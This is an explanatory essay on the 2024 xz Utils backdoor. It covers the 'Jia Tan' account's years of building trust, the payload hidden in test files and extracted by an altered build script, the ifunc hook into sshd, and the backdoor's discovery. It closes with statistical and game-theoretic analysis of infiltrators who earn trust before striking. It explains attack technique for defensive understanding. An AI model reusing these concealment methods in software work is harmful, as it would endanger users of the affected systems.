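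The size of Jia Tan's edits could look more suspicious. Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* that Jia Tan's edits to a file averaged 132 lines, against 47 for Collin. They treat this as one of several warning signs. But translations and documentation come in large blocks, so someone doing that routine work would also have a high average.

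Outside xz, Securelist lists contributions to OSS-Fuzz, to Microsoft's documentation for the C++ language and to wasmtime, which runs programs in the WebAssembly format. It counts more than 500 patches across all projects. If roughly 500 of the commits were in xz, Jia Tan must have done little work elsewhere. When the news broke, Jerry James pointed out on Fedora's developer list that Jia Tan had also contributed to libarchive, another library that handles compressed files, but not since November 2021. The patches to xz began at about that time. The attacker may have tried more than one project before choosing the one with the most tired maintainer, but a few patches to libarchive are weak evidence of that.

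### Who was behind the account?

Nobody has publicly identified the person or people who used the name "Jia Tan". *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book on the case last updated in July 2026, reports this and argues that it may never change. The 2025 studies by Nealon, by Przymus and Durieux, and by Welsh and colleagues examined the account's activity in detail without naming anyone.

The evidence is strongest on whether the names were false. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in data stolen from hacked websites, where addresses in everyday use often turn up. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* found that, for the users with accounts at Proton Mail, an encrypted email service, the accounts' encryption keys dated from the day of the users'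 first posts or a few days before. People can replace their keys, so the accounts could be older. Securelist noticed similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the emails of Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens. Jia Tan also slipped occasionally, signing one commit "Jia Cheong Tan" and sending another from a different address.

It is less certain that Kumar and Ens were sock puppets, false identities run by the same attacker. Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the accounts, and rude, impatient users are common in open source. The Intercept reports that Ens's name reappeared in early 2024, asking for faster updates, although Cox's timeline suggests Ens had disappeared for good after 2022. Collin was still patiently explaining to Ens why XZ for Java ran slower than the new version 5.6.0. Even so, it seems unlikely to be a coincidence that accounts with no history all asked for the same thing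 within the same few weeks.

Several people have tried to work out whether Jia Tan was one person or a team. Securelist points out that the account committed the malicious code outside its usual hours, and suggests that a second person may have taken over or that the attacker may have been in a hurry. Welsh and colleagues found that Jia Tan had sometimes committed harmless code at odd hours too, for example in January 2023, and concluded that the hours alone would not have seemed abnormal.

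Welsh and colleagues also measured the style of Jia Tan's writing on GitHub, including sentence length, punctuation and how positive the wording was. They used a program to sort the texts into groups, and the separation was clearest with two groups. One style is more common in early 2023 and returns in early 2024, while the other dominates from the middle of 2023. The researchers suggest that two people may have shared the account. But one person also writes differently when announcing a feature than when arguing about a bug, and the program would produce groups even if one person had written all the texts. The second group sounds more negative partly because tone was one of the measures used to sort the texts.

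Theories that a government was behind Jia Tan began with time zones. Git, which records a project's history, stores each change, called a commit, with its time and the time zone set on the author's computer. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Alejandro Colomar (2024) counted 676 of Jia Tan's commits at eight hours ahead of universal time, which fits China, Singapore and the Philippines, and 14 at two or three hours ahead. Colomar suggested that Jia Tan made the 14 while visiting an intelligence agency, perhaps Israel's, and drew attention to two unusually large ones from February 2024.

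The theory was discredited within days. In *Re: Analysis on who is Jia Tan*, the programmer Joey Hess (2024) replied that Collin had applied many of the 14 himself, so they would carry his usual time zone. Two days after the first message, Colomar found that another group of odd timestamps, from the weeks of the attack, had a similar innocent cause. He called them a "red herring" and concluded that everything Jia Tan did had been at eight hours ahead of UTC. Collin has since explained in the Tukaani notes that he had asked for the work in the two large commits himself, made small edits to it, and entered it in Jia Tan's name by agreement.

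The remaining evidence is a consistent time zone setting of UTC+8, which anyone can choose in a few seconds. The setting matches the name, which Securelist thinks was meant to suggest someone from Singapore or Malaysia. The attacker may have lived in that part of the world, or may just have been careful to keep a false setting consistent.

The other argument for a state is that few criminals would spend more than two years on unpaid maintenance before getting anything back. A government agency could fund that work, and the backdoor took considerable skill. Securelist compares the operation to the work of well-resourced hacking groups, but also says one person could have run all the identities. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept in 2024 that nothing yet showed whether a state, a hacking group or a lone developer was responsible.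 The amount of work doesn't settle the question, because one person could have made roughly 500 commits in two years, many of them to documentation and translations, in their spare time, which is how Collin had maintained the project for most of its life.

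## What did the attacker do with the access, and how was it discovered?

Jia Tan needed both commit access and release rights to install the backdoor. On 23 February 2024 the attacker used commit access to add the backdoor's main code to the repository, disguised as test data. The next day the attacker used release rights to publish version 5.6.0, whose archive contained an altered build script. When a distribution built its xz package from that archive, the script extracted the hidden code from the test data and added it to liblzma.

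### Code disguised as test data

The xz repository has a folder of small compressed files for testing that xz unpacks valid files and rejects deliberately damaged ones. According to a note in the folder, written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of these files were made by hand, byte by byte, so there is no readable source to review. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* reports that such files are very common in libraries of this type and that nobody was likely to examine new ones carefully.

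On 23 February Jia Tan added five files to the test folder. Two of them carried the attack: a 484-byte file containing a short script, and a 35-kilobyte file containing a longer script and the compiled backdoor. Freund (2024) wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that version 5.6.0 did not use these files in any test. But Collin points out in his review notes on Tukaani that the test script tries to unpack every file in the folder, so the new ones would have looked useful.

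An outsider could have sent the same files as a patch, and Collin might well have accepted them, since a reviewer can't tell much from compressed data. Commit access let Jia Tan add them without risking rejection.

Accounts differ on when the malicious commits began, but preparation had begun by 22 January and the main code arrived on 23 February. The repository and *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) both give the February date for the two files that contained the main code. Collin's notes put the first preparation in January. When he removed the backdoor, he undid eight commits, the oldest of which added two test files for RISC-V, a type of processor. *xz 5.6.1 "good" tests*, by the GitHub user oogali, reproduces the log entry for that commit, dated 22 January. The files did test something real, but Collin noted that the real content would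 have fitted into much smaller files.

Lins and colleagues also point to a November 2021 commit to libarchive, the other compression library Jia Tan worked on. The commit, which the project accepted, replaced a function for printing text with a less safe one. They could not say whether it was related to the backdoor.

### The script in the release archive

Before compiling xz, a packager runs a script called `configure`, which works out what sort of system it is on. This script is built using several helper files, many of which normally appear only in the archive. The attacker altered one of these files, `build-to-host.m4`, raised its version number from 3 to 30 and updated its copyright year, so it would have looked like a newer version to anyone who compared it with the standard copy.

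Russ Cox, who compiled the timeline, explains in *The xz attack shell script* (2024) what happened when a packager built the software:

1. The altered code searched the source files for a particular pattern of characters, which occurred only in the smaller test file.
2. It swapped certain bytes in that file, which turned apparently damaged data into valid data, then unpacked the short script inside and ran it.
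3. The short script unpacked the larger test file, threw away a kilobyte before every two it kept, undid a simple cipher and ran the longer script that came out.
4. The longer script edited the build instructions so that the compiled backdoor became part of liblzma.

The longer script continued only if the system was Linux on a common type of 64-bit processor, with a particular compiler, and the build was for a Debian package or an RPM, the format Fedora uses. Freund thought the attacker added the last condition to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Someone who compiled xz at home from the same archive would normally have got a clean library.

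This step required release rights, which Jia Tan had held for less time than the timeline suggests. Cox counts version 5.4.2, from March 2023, as Jia Tan's first release. According to the notes on Tukaani, Collin built and signed the archives for that version himself, and Jia Tan signed only the tag, a label that marks the version in the code's history. Jia Tan created the archives for versions 5.2.12, 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, and the two with the backdoor. Collin has checked the earlier ones and found nothing malicious.

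Collin had noticed at the time that the archive for 5.4.5 recorded the wrong file owners and permissions, most likely because Jia Tan had run the wrong command, though Jia Tan would not admit it. Collin compared the archive with one he had made himself, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The same comparison for 5.6.0 would probably have shown a difference in `build-to-host.m4`, but he would still have had to realise that it wasn't just a newer version of the file.

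### The hook in liblzma

When a program starts, the system fills in a table with the memory address of each library function the program uses. Many systems then lock the table so that an attacker cannot change it later. The ifunc feature lets a library run a little of its own code to choose the best version of a function for that computer, while the system is still filling in the table.

The backdoor used the ifunc code that "Hans Jansen" had contributed in 2023 to speed up checksums, so it ran before the system locked the table. It then changed the table's entry for `RSA_public_decrypt`, which sshd calls when it checks a user's key, so that sshd called the attacker's version instead.

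The speed improvement was plausible, and Cox accepts that it could have been innocent by itself. He is suspicious mainly because Jansen had no other internet presence and returned in 2024 to promote the backdoored release.

Jia Tan's standing in xz also helped in another project, OSS-Fuzz. Lins and colleagues describe how Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to disable ifunc for xz, and an automatic check labelled the request "ready to merge" because Jia Tan was a listed contact for xz. Collin had confirmed Jia Tan in that role a few months earlier. A Google engineer later explained that project maintainers decide which parts of their code OSS-Fuzz tests.

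All this affected remote logins only on distributions such as Debian and Fedora, whose modified sshd loaded liblzma.

### What the holder of the key could do

A user can log in to sshd with a cryptographic key instead of a password, in which case the user's computer sends a certificate and sshd checks it. On an infected server, the attacker could hide a command inside the certificate. The backdoor checked that the command came from the holder of one particular private key, then ran it before the login finished.

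The command ran with root privileges, which gave the attacker full control of the machine. The attacker could have read or changed any file, installed other software, or created an ordinary-looking account to use later. Lins and colleagues cite a severity rating of 10.0, the maximum on the standard scale. The server appeared to work normally for everyone else, and another attacker who discovered the backdoor could not have used it without the key.

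The attacker apparently had plans beyond sshd. In late February, Jia Tan disabled a check for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can do if someone takes control of it, by adding a stray full stop to a configuration file. The `xz` command uses Landlock but liblzma does not, so this would not have helped the attack on sshd. On 20 March, Collin proposed listing himself and Jia Tan as maintainers of the xz code in the Linux kernel. Cox finds no sign that Collin meant harm, but Jia Tan may have suggested it.

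### A false explanation

Gentoo users saw crashes on the day version 5.6.0 came out. The crashes came from a genuine bug in the ifunc code, which Jia Tan fixed properly.

The backdoor caused the errors in Fedora. On 4 March, Scott (2024) reported in *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* that about 130 of 1,000 tests in a performance-monitoring project had started to fail over the weekend. The failing tests used Valgrind, a tool that runs a program and reports when it accesses memory it should not. The errors were traced to liblzma.

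Richard Jones, a Red Hat programmer handling the xz update in Fedora, could not reproduce the errors at first. By that afternoon he had found that even a program that did nothing but load liblzma triggered them. Since ifunc seemed to be involved, he rebuilt the package without it, and the errors stopped. He had unknowingly disabled the backdoor, because the attacker's script did nothing if ifunc was missing.

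Fedora had told Jia Tan about the Valgrind errors. On 9 March Jia Tan committed a supposed fix, blaming the compiler for causing a false alarm. About an hour later Jia Tan replaced the two malicious test files, saying that the originals contained random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. This change contained the real fix. Jia Tan released version 5.6.1 later that day.

The new version also made the attack easier to maintain because its script could find further instructions in any test file added later, according to *The xz attack shell script*. The attacker would not have needed another excuse to rewrite existing files.

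Jones recorded the bug as fixed within about ten hours of the second change. Fedora updated Rawhide, its development edition, to 5.6.1 and turned ifunc back on. After the backdoor became known, another developer said in the same bug report that Jia Tan had used it to justify making the backdoor bigger. Mark Wielaard read the supposed fix afterwards, found it fairly plausible, and doubted that he would have recognised it as suspicious.

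### Requests to hurry

Jia Tan could publish releases but needed distributions to adopt them, so the attacker asked them to. Jones (2024) recalls that Jia Tan was "very insistent" by email that Fedora should update to 5.6.0. On 25 March, Hans Jansen asked Debian to update to 5.6.1, and other unknown names supported the request. Debian updated two days later.

On 28 March, Jia Tan wrote to Ubuntu as one of the project's maintainers and asked it to take 5.6.1, describing it as a bug-fix release and citing the Valgrind warning as a reason to update. Nader (2024), in *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, replied the next morning that he would look into it more deeply, partly because Debian had just gone back to an older version. The reason for Debian's change became public about seven hours later.

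Maintainers often encourage distributions to update, and packagers usually welcome this, so the requests would have looked odd only to someone who already doubted the release.

### How Freund found it

Andres Freund, who described himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, noticed that logins to his machine, which ran Debian's unstable edition, were using a surprising amount of processor time. In a test with a nonexistent username, sshd took 0.807 seconds to refuse the login, compared with 0.299 seconds before the update. Most of the delay came from the backdoor searching the computer's memory for the functions it needed.

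He also remembered that his automated tests of the Postgres database had produced an odd Valgrind error a few weeks earlier, after a software update. Mark W. (2024) quotes this recollection in a message urging programmers to investigate such errors.

The attacker had taken precautions against this kind of investigation. The slowdown did not appear when Freund started sshd by hand. The backdoor worked only if the program had its usual file path and certain settings matched those of a normal server, and it tried to detect debugging tools. Freund recorded the processor's activity with the backdoor active and inactive, then compared the two recordings to find where they began to differ. This led him to liblzma, then to the test files and the extra code in the archive.

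At first Freund thought someone had tampered with Debian's package. He reported the problem privately to Debian, then to a closed mailing list for distributions, and made it public on 29 March. He did not report it to xz Utils, because Jia Tan, who was committing the code, seemed to be involved. Someone might instead have broken into Jia Tan's computer, but Freund thought this less likely because Jia Tan had been discussing the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

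Others contributed to the investigation. Florian Weimer extracted the compiled backdoor, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to check whether a system was likely to be vulnerable. In a later message, Freund quotes the moderator of the public mailing list as saying that private comments had also improved the announcement.

### Which distributions had shipped it

Debian went back to its older version on 28 March. Most of the affected systems elsewhere were also development or beta editions:

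| Distribution | Edition | xz version | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | Unstable and testing | 5.6.0, then 5.6.1 in unstable | Backdoor could work |
| Fedora | Rawhide | 5.6.0, then 5.6.1 | Backdoor could work, except while ifunc was off |
| Fedora 40 | Beta | 5.6.0 | Jones's workaround had disabled the backdoor |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | Development | 5.6.0 | Ubuntu declined the request for 5.6.1 |
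| Arch Linux | Main edition, updated continuously | 5.6.1 | Its sshd did not load liblzma |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 | In preparation | 5.4.6 | No backdoor |

Red Hat announced that the Fedora 40 beta contained the backdoored version. Jones corrected this on Fedora's mailing list. The source archive was malicious, but the first builds had not got past testing and the later ones had ifunc turned off. Fedora 40 kept ifunc off only because it was in a freeze before its beta release, when packagers avoid unnecessary changes. Jones wrote that they "got lucky for F40", but were less lucky with the next version.

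### Was everyone just lucky?

Fedora's experience is good evidence that the backdoor's discovery depended on luck. Its developers noticed an error nine days after the release and traced it to the backdoored library, but accepted an incorrect explanation. Jones thinks they would probably have missed the hidden code even if they had spent days inspecting the archive. Nobody is known to have found the backdoor by reading code, and Freund might not have investigated if it had run faster.

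A commenter on LWN, a Linux news site, argues that careful vetting would have exposed this particular attacker, Jia Tan, much earlier. The commenter cites the pressure from sock puppets, the mysterious test files, and commit messages that did not match what the commits did. That is easier to say in hindsight, because the sock puppets looked like ordinary rude users and the test files looked like other test files.

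Once Freund was suspicious, open code still helped by letting him compare the repository with the archive, read the commit messages and show other people exactly what he had found. With a closed program, he would have noticed the same half-second delay but would probably have had to report it to the company that made the program and wait. Curious users also helped, since at least two sets of automated tests picked up the Valgrind errors.

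The slow release stages did more to limit the damage than to help people discover the backdoor. They narrowly kept it out of Debian's and Ubuntu's stable editions. Ubuntu 24.04 was due in April and could have been the first finished release with a working backdoor.

A change to systemd might also have defeated the attack. On 29 February, a developer proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma automatically, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. On any distribution that adopted it, sshd would have stopped loading the infected library.

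According to Cox, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont has suggested that this change made the attacker rush. The proposal came five days after version 5.6.0, so it cannot have caused that release, though the idea had come up twice in public in January. The proposal could explain the hurry in March. Even so, distributions would have had to adopt the new systemd before the change affected them, and releases that were nearly finished might have kept the old one. The attacker would also still have controlled xz, whose code many other programs used.

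Luck is the better explanation for the discovery. Freund was the right person to investigate a small delay, and the attacker's code was slow enough to cause one. If he had missed it, the systemd change would eventually have closed the route into sshd, but some stable releases might have shipped with the backdoor first.

### What happened to xz Utils afterwards

Distributions could quickly remove the bad version by going back to an older one, but they also had to consider whether it had infected anything else. Debian stopped building packages on 30 March to reinstall its build machines from the stable edition. Ubuntu delayed its beta by a week and rebuilt every package for the new release.

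GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and disabled the xz repositories, so developers studying the attack had to find the code on the server that Collin had kept for himself. He got his account back on 2 April, and the repositories returned a week later. Collin, writing as Larhzu, explains that GitHub also closed the project's open pull requests and recorded him as the person who closed them. When he tried to reopen them, GitHub closed them again.

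Collin fixed the sabotaged Landlock check on 30 March and removed the backdoor in April. He gave several reasons in his commit message, including that "the maintainer who added the backdoor has disappeared" and that "backdoors are bad for security". He also removed ifunc. He kept the malicious commits in the project's history, although antivirus programs flag them, because the files in those commits do nothing without the missing script.

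On 29 May 2024 Collin released clean versions, including 5.6.2, and published the finished notes from his review of Jia Tan's work. He had considered skipping to 5.8.0 to avoid the compromised 5.6 series but thought 5.6.2 would be clearer. He was still working on the code in December 2025, but he had not finished his promised article by late 2026.

Some harmless traces of Jia Tan also took time to remove. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, which was still in development, contained a clean version of xz that Jia Tan had signed, along with a file named `jia_tan_pubkey.txt`. A developer marked this as something Red Hat had to fix before release, "since we're going to look stupid" otherwise.

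Infected copies were still online in August 2025, when the security company Binarly found at least 35 images on Docker Hub that contained the backdoor. An image is a ready-made bundle of an operating system and other software, and developers often build new images on top of old ones. Some of the 35 came from Debian's maintainers, who declined to remove them because they regarded them as historical development builds that nobody should use on a real system. An attacker with the key could exploit such an image only if someone ran sshd in it and the attacker could connect to it, but a developer who built on one might not know it contained the backdoor.

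## How much does a clean record reveal about a contributor who may be pretending?

When Collin reviewed Jia Tan's commits after the attack, he found most of them sound. A maintainer reading the same work in December 2023 would have correctly concluded that Jia Tan was competent. A long clean record is good evidence of skill, but someone who is pretending will take care to build the same record, so it reveals little about intent.

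### What 300 good changes show

If each of a contributor's changes has the same independent chance p of containing a fault, the chance of n clean changes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A fault rate of 5% would make 300 clean changes in a row almost impossible, while a rate of 0.1% would make them likely. Statisticians usually use the 95% upper bound, the fault rate that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The bound is about 1% for 300 clean changes and 10% for 30.

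This supports maintainers' existing practice of spending their reviewing time on newcomers rather than experienced contributors. With a bound of 1%, they can expect no more than about one faulty change in an experienced contributor's next hundred.

The calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed any fault. If reviewers notice only one fault in five, 300 apparently clean changes give a bound of 5%, because reviewing them is about as informative as reviewing 60 changes perfectly. When a contributor has deliberately hidden a fault, the chance of noticing it may be close to zero, so no realistic number of changes gives a useful bound.

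Relying on a clean record also assumes that future work will resemble past work. That is reasonable for mistakes, since people rarely become careless overnight, but an infiltrator changes behaviour on purpose. Jia Tan's eight known malicious commits all date from 2024, so a random check of earlier work would have found none of them, however large the sample. Even in March 2024, a reviewer who picked 50 of Jia Tan's roughly 500 commits at random would have had about a 43% chance of missing all eight.

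A low rate is also less reassuring when the fault is sabotage, because a single backdoor can ruin a project, while one crash per hundred changes is a nuisance that someone will fix. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, a contributor would need 30,000 clean changes, about ten times the number of commits on xz's main branch.

### Why an infiltrator's record looks the same

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief in the light of evidence, shows how far a record should change a maintainer's mind about intent:

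odds of an infiltrator after seeing the record = odds before × P(record | infiltrator) ÷ P(record | honest)

A contributor's record multiplies the odds that they are an infiltrator by P(record | infiltrator) / P(record | honest), the probability that an infiltrator would produce that record divided by the probability that an honest contributor would. If both are equally likely to make 300 clean changes, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Another 200 clean changes would also leave the odds unchanged if both are equally likely to make them.

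The record does count against some attackers. People who can't program, or who want to do their damage this week, are much less likely than an honest contributor to produce 300 good changes. But a skilled and patient attacker can produce them, and promotion may even make it more likely that a given contributor is one. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Newcomers | Share who persist to promotion | Number promoted |
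|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,998 | 1% | About 100 |
| Infiltrators | 2 | 50% | 1 |

Infiltrators were 1 in 5,000 of the newcomers but are about 1 in 100 of the people promoted. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise fiftyfold because 50% of infiltrators are promoted, compared with 1% of honest newcomers. Promotion favors persistence, and most honest newcomers only want to fix one bug, while infiltrators stay because they came to be promoted.

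The 1% is in line with what Tan and colleagues found in popular projects. The other two numbers are guesses, and most small projects have probably never had an infiltrator. If only 5% of infiltrators lasted until promotion, their share would rise to about 1 in 1,000. The share rises as long as infiltrators are more persistent than ordinary newcomers, which seems safe to assume of people who do this deliberately.

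Promotion is still a reasonable choice. In the example, a maintainer who trusts everyone who reaches the top is right 99% of the time. But the one in a hundred who is pretending has the same rights as everyone else, and the record that justified the promotion does not help identify them.

Good behaviour after promotion is better evidence than good behaviour before it, because by then an infiltrator could have done harm and gained from it. Suppose that an infiltrator with full access has a 10% chance of attacking in any month. After a quiet year, 28% of infiltrators would still be hidden, and infiltrators' share of the people who had behaved well would fall from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 350. Jia Tan had direct commit access for more than a year before the first known malicious commit. A maintainer would have been right to count that year as evidence in Jia Tan's favour, even though Jia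 Tan turned out to be an infiltrator.

### When an enemy stops behaving well

An infiltrator who chooses when to strike is harder to detect than one who strikes at random, and economists have studied how such a person would time the attack. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must repeatedly decide whether to trust another person, who may be a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. Only the other person's actions can show which they are.

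The truth comes out after each round, so an enemy who lies gives himself away. He therefore has to weigh what a lie would gain him now against what being believed would gain him later. He does better to act like a friend while the stakes are low and larger ones lie ahead, and he betrays the person who trusts him once the stakes are high enough. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), whose own work concerns secret intelligence sources, note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in models of this kind.

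Governments face a similar choice with resources such as double agents and broken codes, which they usually risk exposing when they use them. Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* considers whether to use such a resource today or save it for something more important. Jia Tan held release rights for months before misusing them in February 2024. Przymus and Durieux point out that this was a busy period for xz, shortly before new releases were due from Red Hat and Debian.

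Sobel's result is awkward for a trust ladder, which raises the stakes step by step. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an adviser who gives information to a decision-maker who may have a hidden bias. One of the two sets how much is at stake in each round. If the bias is large, the stakes have to grow by a factor of 4b² each round, where b is the size of the bias. This makes the future just valuable enough for a biased decision-maker to consider behaving well now.

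With b = 1 and four rounds, the first round carries about 1% of the total stakes and the last about 75%. This schedule gives a biased decision-maker a reason to behave well in the early rounds. In the last round, she has no later rounds to gain from behaving well, so she stops, with most of the stakes still to be decided.

The adviser in this model accepts that because some honest cooperation with a biased partner is better than none. The total at stake is also fixed, which limits the loss in the last round. Neither holds for xz Utils, where the harm from the backdoor could have far outweighed the good from two years of patches and translations.

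Projects still have good reasons to give new contributors little access at first. In earlier models that Atakan and colleagues summarise, low initial stakes allow well-meaning partners to build lasting cooperation, and laboratory experiments with a two-round version support the idea. A contributor who betrays a project at that stage can also do little damage. The models are less reassuring about someone prepared to wait for the highest level of access.

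Sobel's model assumes that a friend always tells the truth, as Morris (2001) points out in *Political Correctness*. It also assumes that the truth becomes known after every round, whereas a backdoor can stay hidden for years. Morris describes a later version in which even honest advisers receive unreliable information, so a false statement need not be a lie. Software is much closer to this version because honest programmers often make mistakes. Jia Tan disabled the Landlock check with a stray full stop that could easily have passed for a typing error.

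In Morris's model, concern for reputation can make a bad adviser give less biased advice, which Morris calls the discipline effect. Similarly, the xz attacker did useful work for more than two years to look trustworthy. But concern for reputation can also make a good adviser say something untrue to avoid looking biased. Likewise, if projects treated every binary test file as a sign of an infiltrator, some honest contributors would stop adding them, and the software would be less well tested.

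### Why newcomers have to pay

In Sobel's model, an enemy can betray someone only once because nobody will believe him afterwards, but on the internet he can come back under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999 manuscript, published in a journal in 2001), Friedman and Resnick worked out how far a community can still cooperate when its members can freely change their names.

The model is a game with many players. In each round, every player meets a random partner and either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up any name's past actions. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players, but a player can also take a new name at any time and look exactly like a newcomer.

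If people had to keep their names, they could all cooperate and use the next round to punish anyone who had cheated. If they can change names freely, a cheat can take the 2 points and return as an apparently innocent newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence, but then one malicious player or one mistaken keypress would end cooperation for everyone.

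In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who cheat them some of the time. After this first round, the newcomers count as established too. A player who cheats and then changes names has to start over as a newcomer, so an old name in good standing is worth more than the gain from cheating once.

In a large community where mistakes are rare and a tenth of the players leave each round, established players need to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. The average player then gets about 5% less than if everyone cooperated. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement in a large community does noticeably better if people sometimes make mistakes. Honest newcomers are cheated too, because the community can't tell them apart from cheats with new names.

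In open source, the dues are months of unpaid work and careful review. These dues are more productive than the ones in the game, because the project gets patches it wanted anyway. Open-source projects also tend to make newcomers both give something to established members and spend time on low-stakes dealings first. Friedman and Resnick find that the first requirement is more efficient than the second.

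The dues deter people who have little to gain. Someone who only wants to post one advertisement is unlikely to translate error messages for a year first. In the game, cheating a cooperator gains only one extra point, so modest dues are enough to deter it. But an attacker who could log in to servers all over the world might gain enough to justify far more than two years of part-time work.

Friedman and Resnick discuss this problem using entry fees paid in money. In their example, a fee hurts rich players only a hundredth as much as poor ones. It would have to be at least 100 to outweigh a one-point gain for a rich player, but a poor player who cooperates for an average lifetime of ten rounds earns only about 10 points and would stay away. They also find that when some players have more to gain than others, even the best level of dues would exclude some people and fail to deter others from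 cheating regularly. A project that doubled its waiting period would probably lose busy volunteers before it lost a well-funded attacker.

A clean record may also be getting easier to build. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to help attackers produce believable contributions with less effort. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that the person running it doesn't gain credibility from them.

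Another limit of the game is that each player uses only one name at a time. At xz, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" had no record of useful work, yet their complaints added to the pressure on Collin. If one person was behind several of these names, that person had to do useful work to earn trust under only one of them, "Jia Tan".

Friedman and Resnick propose a remedy that doesn't require people to publish their legal names. A trusted intermediary would check each person's real identity and certify a single pseudonym for them in each community. It would use a blind signature, a cryptographic method that works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The signature comes through onto the pseudonym, which the intermediary never sees. Everyone else could then be confident that two certified names in the same community belonged to different people.

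Limiting each person to one certified pseudonym would have made it harder to invent the people who supported Jia Tan at xz, though Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that someone could get extra pseudonyms by borrowing other people's identities. It would not have exposed Jia Tan, because an attacker with no past to hide needs only one pseudonym.

Requiring a long period of work before promotion still makes failure a serious setback for an attacker. The name "Jia Tan" has been useless since the backdoor was discovered in March 2024, and the attacker would have to start again from a first patch to gain the same standing elsewhere. The xz attack took more than two years, so a lone attacker could make only a few such attempts in a career, although a team could run several at once.

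### Did Jia Tan's record contain warning signs?

Two studies from 2025 looked for signs that might have given the attacker away. Przymus and Durieux collected 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages. They read and labelled the discussions and code reviews by hand, and used a program to classify 91,263 changed lines. They also checked 62 email addresses against Have I Been Pwned, a database of leaked accounts.

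Przymus and Durieux found behaviour that looks suspicious in retrospect. Jia Tan's apparent expertise changed quickly, and the account put an unusual amount of time into the project and was involved in nearly everything. But all except eight of its commits appear harmless, and Przymus and Durieux conclude that such behaviour is often impossible to tell apart from that of an enthusiastic and skilled contributor. They also acknowledge that they knew the outcome, had no access to private conversations and studied a single case.

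An honest person could easily match this description. A project that treated eagerness as a warning sign would have turned away John, the student who suggested his own promotion at the Apache project Pluto.

Some of Jia Tan's actions were more informative because they shifted control of the project. Przymus and Durieux list an apparent purpose and a security effect for each kind of activity. For example, the move to GitHub made xz more visible, but they believe it also gave Jia Tan ownership of the project's account there. Jia Tan also created a bug report template with Jia Tan's email address instead of Collin's. A maintainer could have asked about changes like these without deciding whether Jia Tan was sincere. Each change had a reasonable explanation, though. An active co-maintainer might well be the right person to receive bug reports, for instance.

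Welsh and colleagues looked for signals that software could monitor automatically, using commits, GitHub discussions and mailing-list messages from 2008 to 2025. They examined the size and timing of edits, the style of Jia Tan's writing, and a network that linked each author to the files they had changed. Jia Tan's centrality, a measure of importance in the network, peaked at about the same times as the malicious changes, but any contributor who is taking over a project will become more central to it.

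The figures on edit size are also less clear than the averages suggest. Jia Tan's 697 file changes varied widely in size, with a standard deviation of 492 lines, so a few very large changes must account for much of the high average. The comparison is with Collin, who had run the project for well over a decade and made 1,973 file changes in the same period. Judging whether Jia Tan was unusual would require comparing the account with many other new maintainers.

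Welsh and colleagues present their work as a position paper and did not test the signals on other projects, so they have no false-alarm rate. Even a good detector would struggle because infiltrators are so rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it flags 90% of infiltrators and only 5% of honest contributors. It would flag about 500 honest people and probably both infiltrators among the 10,000 newcomers in the earlier example. If it were applied only to the people promoted, it would flag about five honest contributors and probably the one infiltrator, so each person flagged would have about a 15% chance of being an infiltrator.

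That might justify a closer look at someone's work, but it hardly justifies an accusation. A maintainer who accused all six would insult five of the project's most committed volunteers, some of whom would leave. Przymus and Durieux describe the same dilemma, in which too much scrutiny drives away good contributors and too little leaves the project exposed.

Welsh and colleagues propose a gentler use for the signals, which is to choose files for security testing. Their system would select files over which an author is gaining influence while that author's relationships with other developers are changing. A false alarm would take some computer time and perhaps an hour of somebody's attention, but nobody would be accused. At xz, this might have drawn attention to the folder of test files, but the tester would have found compressed data that was supposed to look damaged.

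Attackers can also read the research. One who knew that a project measured the size and timing of commits could split large changes into small ones and keep regular hours. The attacker would find it harder to avoid eventually making a change that benefits them, but by the time they make it, they may already have the right to publish it.

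## How often is earned trust abused, compared with other ways into a project?

Very few attackers are known to have gained their access to an established open-source project by volunteering first, as in the xz case. Most who get malicious code into such a project steal a maintainer's login or exploit the project's automated systems.

Lists of attacks often obscure how frequently earned trust is abused, because they use one label for infiltrators, maintainers who began sincerely but attacked a project's users years after gaining their trust, and thieves who used an innocent maintainer's account. Only the first two count as failures of promotion, because in a theft the project had trusted the right person.

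The *Catalog of Supply Chain Compromises*, from the cloud software industry group CNCF TAG Security, has 84 entries from 1975 to 2024 and labels eight of them "Malicious Maintainer". Two of these, ua-parser-js and the pair coa and rc, were account thefts, and two were protests by genuine maintainers. In another two, a stranger took over software that its previous developer had sold or abandoned. That leaves xz and event-stream, 2 of the 84 entries, as abuses of earned trust.

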